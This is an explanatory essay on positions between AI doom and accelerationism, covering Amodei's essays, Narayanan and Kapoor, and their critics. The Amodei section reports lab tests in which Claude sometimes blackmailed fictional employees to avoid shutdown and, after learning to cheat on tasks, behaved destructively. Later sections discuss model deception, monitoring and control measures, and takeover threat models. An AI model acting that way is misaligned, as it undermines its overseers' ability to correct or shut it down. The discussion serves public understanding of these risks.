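# Middle positions between AI doom and accelerationism

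## The two camps and what it means to stand between them

Since about 2023, two camps have dominated public argument about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). One thinks advanced AI could escape human control and perhaps kill everyone, and wants strong measures to prevent this. The other wants AI built as fast as possible and opposes most restrictions on it. Some writers belong to neither camp. Two widely read attempts at a middle position are *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The two essays nonetheless disagree about how much AI will change the world and how soon.

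### Why safety advocates fear losing control

"Safety advocates" is the neutral name for people who want strong measures against catastrophic risks from AI. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain and belongs to neither camp, summarized their argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Whatever goal a superintelligent system has, it will be better able to achieve it with more resources and with nobody able to shut it down, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The Earth holds a lot of resources and humans might shut the system down, so it would have a reason to remove them even if it didn't hate them. Engineers could try giving it the goal of protecting humanity, but Buterin thinks nobody knows how to do that in a way that would still work once the system faced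 a situation its makers hadn't expected.

A pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors to rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might leave none. Buterin concedes that this argument is speculative and has many steps. He takes it seriously because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny, but that is not a very strong reason, since nobody had a superintelligence to test it on. He also cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10% on average. These estimates are opinions, though they come from people who work in the field. Humans could also lose control and survive, becoming something like pets while machines that think faster and know more make all the decisions that matter.

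These worries predate chatbots. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to them in 2005, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an account of the quarrel that leans towards the accelerationists. Until ChatGPT's success in late 2022, the subject belonged mostly to internet rationalists and to effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. The first thousand or more signatories included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May leaders at the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety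 that referred to a "risk of extinction".

### Why accelerationists fear delay

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. "Beff Jezos" announced the online movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", in a May 2022 tweet. Forbes later identified the person behind the pseudonym as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, begin their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) with thermodynamics. They think the universe favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing energy. In their view, life is one such arrangement, intelligence is a faster-working version of it, and capitalism is also a form of intelligence.

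Jezos and bayeslord then apply this reasoning to policy. They argue that a market tries many things at once and keeps what works, while a regulator relies on a crude model of a system too chaotic to predict, and each new prohibition narrows the range of things that anyone tries. According to their paraphrase of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that over-regulation slows the advance of civilisation by reducing variance.

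The argument about markets doesn't depend on the thermodynamics. It is weak because it assumes that failures stay small. Trial and error works when the rest of society survives a failed trial, and safety advocates argue that society might not survive a failed trial with superintelligence.

A simpler argument for speed is that waiting does harm, and Buterin accepts much of it. He points to a century of life expectancy figures in which even the world wars are only dips in a long rise, which he credits to better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure. He thinks the US drug regulator is far too willing to delay approvals. He says bioethicists treat twenty deaths in a botched experiment as a tragedy but 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. By the same reasoning, if AI might speed up medicine in general, a ten-year pause could also lead to deaths, though nobody could ever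 list them. The number would depend on how much AI can do for medicine, which is a disputed empirical question.

E/acc's founders do not dismiss risk altogether. The New Atlantis reports that both have repeatedly backed work on aligning AI with human welfare, and that they object to using fear as the main guide for technology. Many people would find their view of biology alarming, though. In the *Notes* they declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and Jezos expects that minds will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

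### Where the labels came from

In the 2000s, "doomer" meant someone who expected dwindling oil to bring down industrial civilisation. In the AI debate, it means someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The term is often hostile, and accelerationists use it, along with "decel" (for "decelerationist"), to mock people.

The e/acc camp, by contrast, chose its own name, as a jab at effective altruism (EA). In a live discussion transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety". Technology figures including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, took up the cause, and some of these supporters added "e/acc" to their online profiles. It is unclear how many of them care about the thermodynamics.

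Many people reject the label that others would give them. Amodei complains that because his company studies risks, people take him for a "doomer" who expects AI to be mostly bad, a view he says he does not hold at all. The journalist Matthew Yglesias thinks the word misdescribes nearly everyone it is applied to. In *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), he observes that nobody calls a person who wants rules for power stations an "electricity doomer", and that few of those who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed. They say the technology could ruin us if we proceed carelessly. On the other side, Buterin sympathizes with e/acc in many contexts but still coined a different name for his own view.

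Yglesias also thinks true accelerationists are as rare as true doomers, which undermines the usual picture even more. In his view, most people who argue against the doomers are "superintelligence skeptics", who regard AI as the latest product of Silicon Valley and have the same opinions about it that they had about crypto or social media. He calls them normalizers, and they include both people who like the technology industry and people who loathe it.

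### Three questions on one line

Safety advocates and accelerationists both expect AI to be among the most important things that ever happened. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, says that both camps sincerely believe their proposals "could affect the future of countless humans". Normalizers deny that AI will be so important, so they have no natural place on a line that runs from doom to acceleration. The line combines at least three questions: how large and fast the change will be, how dangerous it is, and whether governments should slow or restrict development.

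Much of the dispute about size and speed is about what sets the pace. One possibility is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does further research. The best-known account of this is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years. The other possibility is diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. In their text published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish diffusion from adoption. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a tool, while diffusion is the wider social process by which use increases. For a disruptive technology, diffusion can require new ways of organising firms, new norms and new laws. People who think recursive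 self-improvement sets the pace therefore expect change over years, while those who think diffusion does expect it over decades.

How fast people expect AI to change the world is a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is. Accelerationists expect vast change and welcome it. Someone who expects slow change may still dread its effects on jobs or public trust.

Views about government also depend on how much a person trusts whoever would restrict AI. Buterin ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or held by a single group with a ten-year head start. The group varied between polls and could be a corporation, a government, or a multinational body. A majority chose delay in every poll. His followers are hardly a representative sample of the public, but the result shows how a person can fear both AI and a licensing scheme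 that leaves a few groups in control of it.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in OpenAI, holds an extreme view of AI's pace and a moderate view of its danger. He told an audience at the Wharton business school in January 2025 that the transformation would go "at a faster speed than anything else in history", according to Knowledge at Wharton. In an interview with the Associated Press, Liedtke's *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (2025), he said that he does not worry much about a risk on the scale of driving to the airport, but that a risk to human existence would be a reason to put more energy into protection and steering. Asked whether it was time to ease up on regulating technology, he said yes.

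Hoffman's own vocabulary blurs the difference between believing AI is dangerous and wanting to stop it. In *Superagency*, the book he was promoting, he and Greg Beato sort people into doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers. According to reading notes on the blog jarango, the book's doomers believe that in the worst case superintelligence might destroy humanity. In Knowledge at Wharton's account of the lecture, doomers think AI is an existential threat "that should be stopped". These definitions cover different people. Amodei, for example, thinks that most of us underestimate how bad the risks could be, but he runs a company that builds AI.

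### The two essays and their neighbours

Several others have claimed the middle ground. Buterin calls his position "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines and secure software, and be more careful with AI than with any other technology. By January 2025, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), he was also proposing legal liability and a worldwide "soft pause" in hardware that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99%, a drastic measure for a moderate. Hoffman's "bloomers" are cautious optimists who would keep moving forward with AI but slow down slightly at times, although the Kirkus Reviews reviewer of *Superagency* found the book's ideas on regulation friendly to industry. The ten-point "AI Realist Manifesto"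 of 2023 says that AI is dangerous and expects smaller failures to give warning before any catastrophe. It supports a voluntary slowdown by the laboratories but opposes one imposed by governments.

Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor each define their position by what they oppose, and they oppose different things. Amodei rejects the name "doomer" and two forecasts about the speed and size of AI's effects, both of which he calls "extreme". One is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. The other is that even better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because data is short or society is slow. He does not argue against accelerationism by name, though he dislikes the way many public figures in the AI risk debate, and AI company leaders too, talk about the future as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.

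Narayanan and Kapoor reject both "utopian and dystopian visions" of AI. They object that people on both sides tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species", and they compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which transformed a great deal but stayed under human control. This puts them close to Yglesias's normalizers, and they dispute the premise that the two camps share. Amodei largely accepts it. His essay covers the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which he thinks could come as early as 2026. In their Knight First Amendment Institute text, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades.

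## Amodei: both the benefits and the dangers are underrated

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) opens by explaining why Amodei had until then talked mostly about AI's risks. He thinks market forces will bring many of the benefits whatever he says, while the dangers depend on choices people have yet to make, so work on the dangers achieves more. He also did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own company, and he dislikes the science-fiction tone of enthusiasts who describe a future of uploaded minds and space travel. He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people need hope as well as fear. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 companion essay about risks, he found it odd that neither accelerationists nor safety advocates had offered anything inspiring to fight for.

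The essay assumes that everything goes right. Amodei does not predict that it will.

### A country of geniuses

The powerful AI Amodei describes could do anything a person can do through a computer, such as writing code, ordering materials or telling laboratory staff which experiment to run. It could work alone on tasks that take weeks. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or as a team. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

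Such a country couldn't transform the world in days, because hardware takes time to build and cells take time to grow. But Amodei doesn't believe that its effect would be small, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster, especially if they could also act in the world. He concedes that careful writers, including Yglesias and the economist Tyler Cowen, have raised the possibility of a small effect, though he doubts that they fully believe it.

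To work out what would happen instead, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring another pilot does little good. Amodei wants people to think about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. How much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon, depends on what else the task needs.

Intelligence often needs time to produce results. Animal experiments can take months however clever the experimenter is, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sometimes intelligence needs more data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and fears also get in the way, and Amodei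 thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Intelligence also can't overcome physical limits such as the speed of light. Amodei expects most of these limits, apart from the laws of physics, to loosen over time. Clever researchers might learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or design a bigger particle accelerator.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, but only in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, and that this will matter less than people imagine, because the other limits would still determine how fast science outside AI advances. He has since given the subject much more attention.

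### Working through the biology forecast

Amodei started his career as a biologist, and his most detailed forecast is about biology. He pictures AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs the robots or people who run them, and invents new methods, rather than as a tool for analysing data.

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that opens up a whole field, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or mRNA vaccines. He thinks these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. If powerful AI raised the rate to ten a year, five to ten years would produce as many as humans alone would make in 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

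Amodei thinks more intelligence would raise the rate this much partly because the same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill and not luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. And since many discoveries don't depend on each other, researchers could pursue several at once. This is decent evidence that talent has been scarce, but much weaker evidence for a tenfold increase, which Amodei calls a guess.

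The forecast also requires the rest of biology to keep up. Suppose the big discoveries account for half of progress, AI speeds them up tenfold, and the other half stays as slow as before. If the two halves add together, biology moves 5.5 times as fast and a decade brings 55 years of progress. But if each treatment needs a discovery followed by ordinary development, and the two used to take equally long, development now takes up nearly all the time and biology moves less than twice as fast. Amodei avoids this problem because he expects AI to speed up nearly everything biologists do, and he thinks clinical trials will go faster when the drugs work better.

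Amodei doubts that even powerful AI could fit a century of progress into one year. More copies of the AI can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the last. If a treatment needs six successive four-month rounds of animal tests, the testing takes two years whether the laboratory has ten researchers or ten million. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because that mainly requires more work in parallel.

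His list of what the compressed century might bring includes prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, a doubling of the human lifespan to 150, and reductions of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He admits that he used no rigorous method. For cancer, he points to death rates falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by about 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%, so AI would have to improve on the trend as well as compress it. The lifespan forecast is shakier, because life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century mostly as a result of fewer people dying young, and slowing ageing is a different problem, as Amodei acknowledges.

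### Poverty, politics and the entente strategy

Amodei is less confident about problems where the obstacles are mostly human. He doubts that intelligence can do as much about corruption and weak institutions as about disease. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. For economic growth, he offers only a "dream scenario" of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would not happen by default. Economic output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Growth of 20% a year would raise the African figure to about $12,000 in a decade.

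Amodei is even less hopeful about politics. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy or peace, and he worries that it could give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He says the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

His response is the "entente strategy", named after a paper the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, was then preparing. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its rivals' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better by giving up and accepting the same offer. Amodei hopes this could produce an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, with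 democracies permanently dominant.

The strategy works only if the coalition can control the AI it builds. A government deciding whether to race can't assume this, although an essay about everything going right can.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, attacked the strategy on this point the same month. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he calls it a "suicide race" because he thinks both sides would lose, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks people are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, than to knowing how to control it. He also argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

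Tegmark proposes "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as driving cars or developing medicines. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for drugs and aircraft. Companies would have to show quantitatively that AGI was safe before deploying it, and the rules would also cover its development. Tegmark thinks that each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, since none wants to lose control to a machine, and that the US and China could then press other countries to follow.

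If control is as far off as Tegmark believes, his objection is decisive, because a lead in building something uncontrollable is useless. His argument about China is less convincing. It depends on the Chinese government seeing the same danger and restraining its own companies, but Amodei argued in January 2026 that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. A commenter on Tegmark's post thought the crux was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. That seems right, since someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is much more likely might accept a dangerous race to prevent it. Another commenter was dismayed that "the good guys" at Anthropic were speeding up the race.

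### Attacks from the other side

In 2025 some prominent opponents of restrictions on AI also attacked Amodei, but for his warnings and his company's conduct rather than for the essay. In June Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei replied on a podcast that he had never said anything like that and called the claim an outrageous lie. In October David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that would favour it, a practice known as regulatory capture. Amodei responded with a public statement stressing how much of the administration's AI policy Anthropic supported.

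Anthropic's record on state laws counts somewhat against the charge, because the company has backed rules that burden it more than they burden a start-up. It supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to be open about their safety practices. Amodei says the company specifically sought to spare smaller firms that were unlikely to build such models.

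### What Amodei means by doomerism

*The Adolescence of Technology* imagines a national security adviser who learns that a country of 50 million geniuses is about to appear. The adviser would worry that the country might have hostile aims, that terrorists might hire its citizens, or that a dictator or company might use it to seize power. Even if the country were peaceful, it could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could itself be destabilising. Amodei still thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

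Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the loudest and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says the backlash left politicians preoccupied with AI's opportunities just as real danger came closer.

He also rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. The argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text.

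But he does not conclude that AI will simply do as people ask. In a laboratory test, when Anthropic's researchers told the company's model Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the training tasks. Nobody would have guessed that remedy from a general theory of power-seeking. These results make the theory look too simple, but they also show how poorly the developers understand their models.

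Amodei proposes addressing these risks by training models on a written "constitution" of values, examining their internal workings, monitoring them in use and publishing any failures. He also wants legislation, because not every company will do this voluntarily. He thinks it should start with transparency requirements and become stricter only if evidence of danger grows, since rules can backfire and sceptics might be right.

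A post from the law library at the University of Illinois Chicago, *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, describes Amodei's essay as attempting a middle path between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, criticizes this approach as "asymmetric bothsidesism" and objects that Amodei narrows the range of possible actions and attacks anyone who speaks too plainly. Amodei's preference for waiting works if small failures come before large ones, but it could be disastrous if the first strong evidence is a catastrophe.

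### The call to slow down

By September 2026 Amodei wanted more than transparency. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

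The essay appeared three days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026).

Amodei's position has changed a lot since 2024. In the January essay he had already written that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's own work and that models might be only one or two years from building their successors unaided, a process he had left to a footnote in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The call to slow down also fits badly with an entente strategy that depends on "scaling quickly", although he says progress would still seem fast.

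He remains at least as hopeful about the benefits. In 2024 he expected the great medical advances within five to ten years of powerful AI's arrival. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the *next* five to ten years.

According to the blogger Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, the plan has three steps, and only one is a commitment by Anthropic itself. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, with desks and access badges. The other two steps are requests to the rest of the industry. Evaluators on the premises can make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but their presence does not by itself slow anything down.

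### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Tegmark signed it, as did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Verdon, the founder of e/acc. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, and that the share sale raised over $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

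*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, of dropping in February its unilateral commitments to pause development, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories disagree on almost everything but see the danger in a company that thinks "its own dominance is the greater good". Soares and Verdon could sign the same text because it objects to Anthropic's conduct and power and takes no position on how fast anyone else should build AI.

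Soares (2026) made a separate case the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He admits he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He also criticises Amodei for changing the subject when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked in September whether AI could kill all humans.

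Amodei defends Anthropic's decision to build AI by arguing that staying out would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He says that by building carefully and still succeeding commercially, Anthropic can make rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he adds that the chance of disaster is not fixed, as in a roll of the dice, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

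This is a good argument for having careful developers. It also makes the charge about the February change more serious, because a commitment to pause is a promise to hold a model back.

Amodei's position also suits his business. Promises of cures attract investors, and warnings make the product sound powerful. Quartz described the January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Tegmark noted that most industries, including tobacco and oil, have found creative arguments against regulation. Amodei has acknowledged the problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January he listed AI companies among the dangers and called it "somewhat awkward" to say so as the head of one.

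Amodei's financial interest in Anthropic is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't refute them. Academics with no AI company to promote, such as Bengio, also warn about loss of control, and readers can examine the biology forecast step by step. His call for a slowdown is somewhat more credible because a real one could cost Anthropic money. His financial interest matters most for his claim that the world is safer with Anthropic in the AI race. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so outsiders have to rely heavily on the judgement of people who have become very rich from the company.

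## Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as a normal technology

While Amodei expects powerful AI to loosen most of the limits on progress, Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside AI to keep setting the pace however capable it becomes. They use "AI is normal technology" to describe today's AI as a tool rather than a humanlike mind, to predict that its largest effects will take decades, and to argue that people can and should stay in control of it. They think staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They describe this as the median outcome they foresee and give no probabilities.

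In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduce their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain lies between what AI can do and its effects on society. They say anyone who accepts the chain accepts the thesis, and they call this "a very weak claim". Hardly anyone would deny that the chain exists, but it is a strong claim that none of its links will get much shorter.

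### From invention to wider adaptation

The chain begins with invention, meaning new methods such as large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think hardware, cost and researchers' habits limit its speed. For example, the field neglected neural networks for decades because other ideas were more popular.

Next, developers have to turn the method into a reliable product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but the process took more than two decades because testing unreliable cars on public roads at full scale was unsafe.

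Then people have to learn to use the product. One survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but they used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Finally, organisations and laws have to adapt. The main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could work out these changes only by experimenting.

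Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to spot. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

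Since the thesis is about these later stages, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the disappointing performance of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, shouldn't have made anyone more confident in it, and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone less confident. This is consistent, but it means that most AI news can't count against the thesis, so the evidence has to come from how people use AI. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day, but that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation may be bad product design, which a company can fix quickly.

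### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate about AI's dangers. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI rather than with people working unaided.

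Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which AI could escape control. It would become capable enough to gain a lot of power, then use that power against human interests. Safety advocates doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

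Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI mostly come from ordinary engineering and computer security. Auditors can test a system before anyone relies on it, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves oddly. Designers can limit its access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and add circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones.

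They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control. Something similar happened in factories, where people who once did the manual work now monitor assembly lines, program robots and check quality. People would also have to specify what they want from AI, which is harder than it sounds, as it is when outsourcing software development.

Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will be the main reason people stay in charge of AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. This holds only if companies pay for their AI's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries, including mining and meatpacking, where firms neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost, and they want regulation to do the same for AI.

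Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose alignment, but they don't want to depend on it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so they would put the main defences in spam filters and secure browsers. As for an AI with goals of its own, they expect companies to try a system on minor tasks first, where one that took instructions too literally would fail long before anyone gave it much responsibility.

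This is a good answer to a clumsy AI but a poor one to a deceptive AI, which could behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it lying. Safety advocates doubt that those advantages will last. The essay also leaves out military AI, although armed forces may have the strongest reasons to hand power to machines.

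### Derek Thompson and "extraordinary" intervention

The case for slow economic change and the case for safety rest on different arguments, and Narayanan and Kapoor say a reader can consistently accept one without the other. A company may need years to reorganise itself around AI, but a criminal can misuse it without reorganising anything. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

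In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts only the economic half of the argument that AI is a normal technology. By Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, he thinks the economy looks normal so far: growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. But he thinks AI's risks are abnormal, because dangerous abilities emerge that even the developers did not foresee. He concludes that governments may need "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

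Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Since Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", they proposed three marks of it:

- The intervention is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that someone expects and nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
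- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Narayanan and Kapoor demand a stronger justification for an intervention the more of these features it has. They regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and export controls on chips as modest. A licensing system that let officials decide which models could be released would be much more extreme.

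Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials. Like restrictions on AI models, this screening burdens suppliers who have harmed nobody, in anticipation of an attack, so the two approaches don't separate very neatly on these points. Their real objection to restricting models is that it would be more burdensome and less effective.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons to argue that nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous technology, would be harder for AI. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy, and it worked at least partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. The basic techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government determined to keep capabilities from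 spreading would therefore have to restrict more and more, first downloadable models and then perhaps research. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some.

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead invest in resilience, which means strengthening many defences across society. When the internet brought new kinds of attack, people responded with better software testing, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided humans at finding software vulnerabilities. Anyone could download these tools, and they became core tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. The two want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power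 grids, and closer tracking of dangerous biological materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. They also admit that the US government is bad at this sort of work, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. By May 2026 they could point to little federal action beyond a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination.

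Resilience may be the better policy, but it doesn't protect a hospital with old software if nobody carries it out. This is the biggest weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run by giving defenders time, so their practical disagreement with Thompson may be mostly about how long restrictions should last and how much to rely on them.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes a dilemma about making AI widely available. Wide availability prevents a few companies or governments from accumulating too much power, and it gives defenders good tools. But if uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, wide availability also makes somebody more likely to unleash it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think compromise can remove this conflict.

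### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied on behalf of its publisher, the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). His main objection is that AI will begin recursively improving itself within about two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be capable enough to make any list of things AI can't do obsolete. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the automation of AI research will increase gradually, but says that a gradual increase can still be extremely steep.

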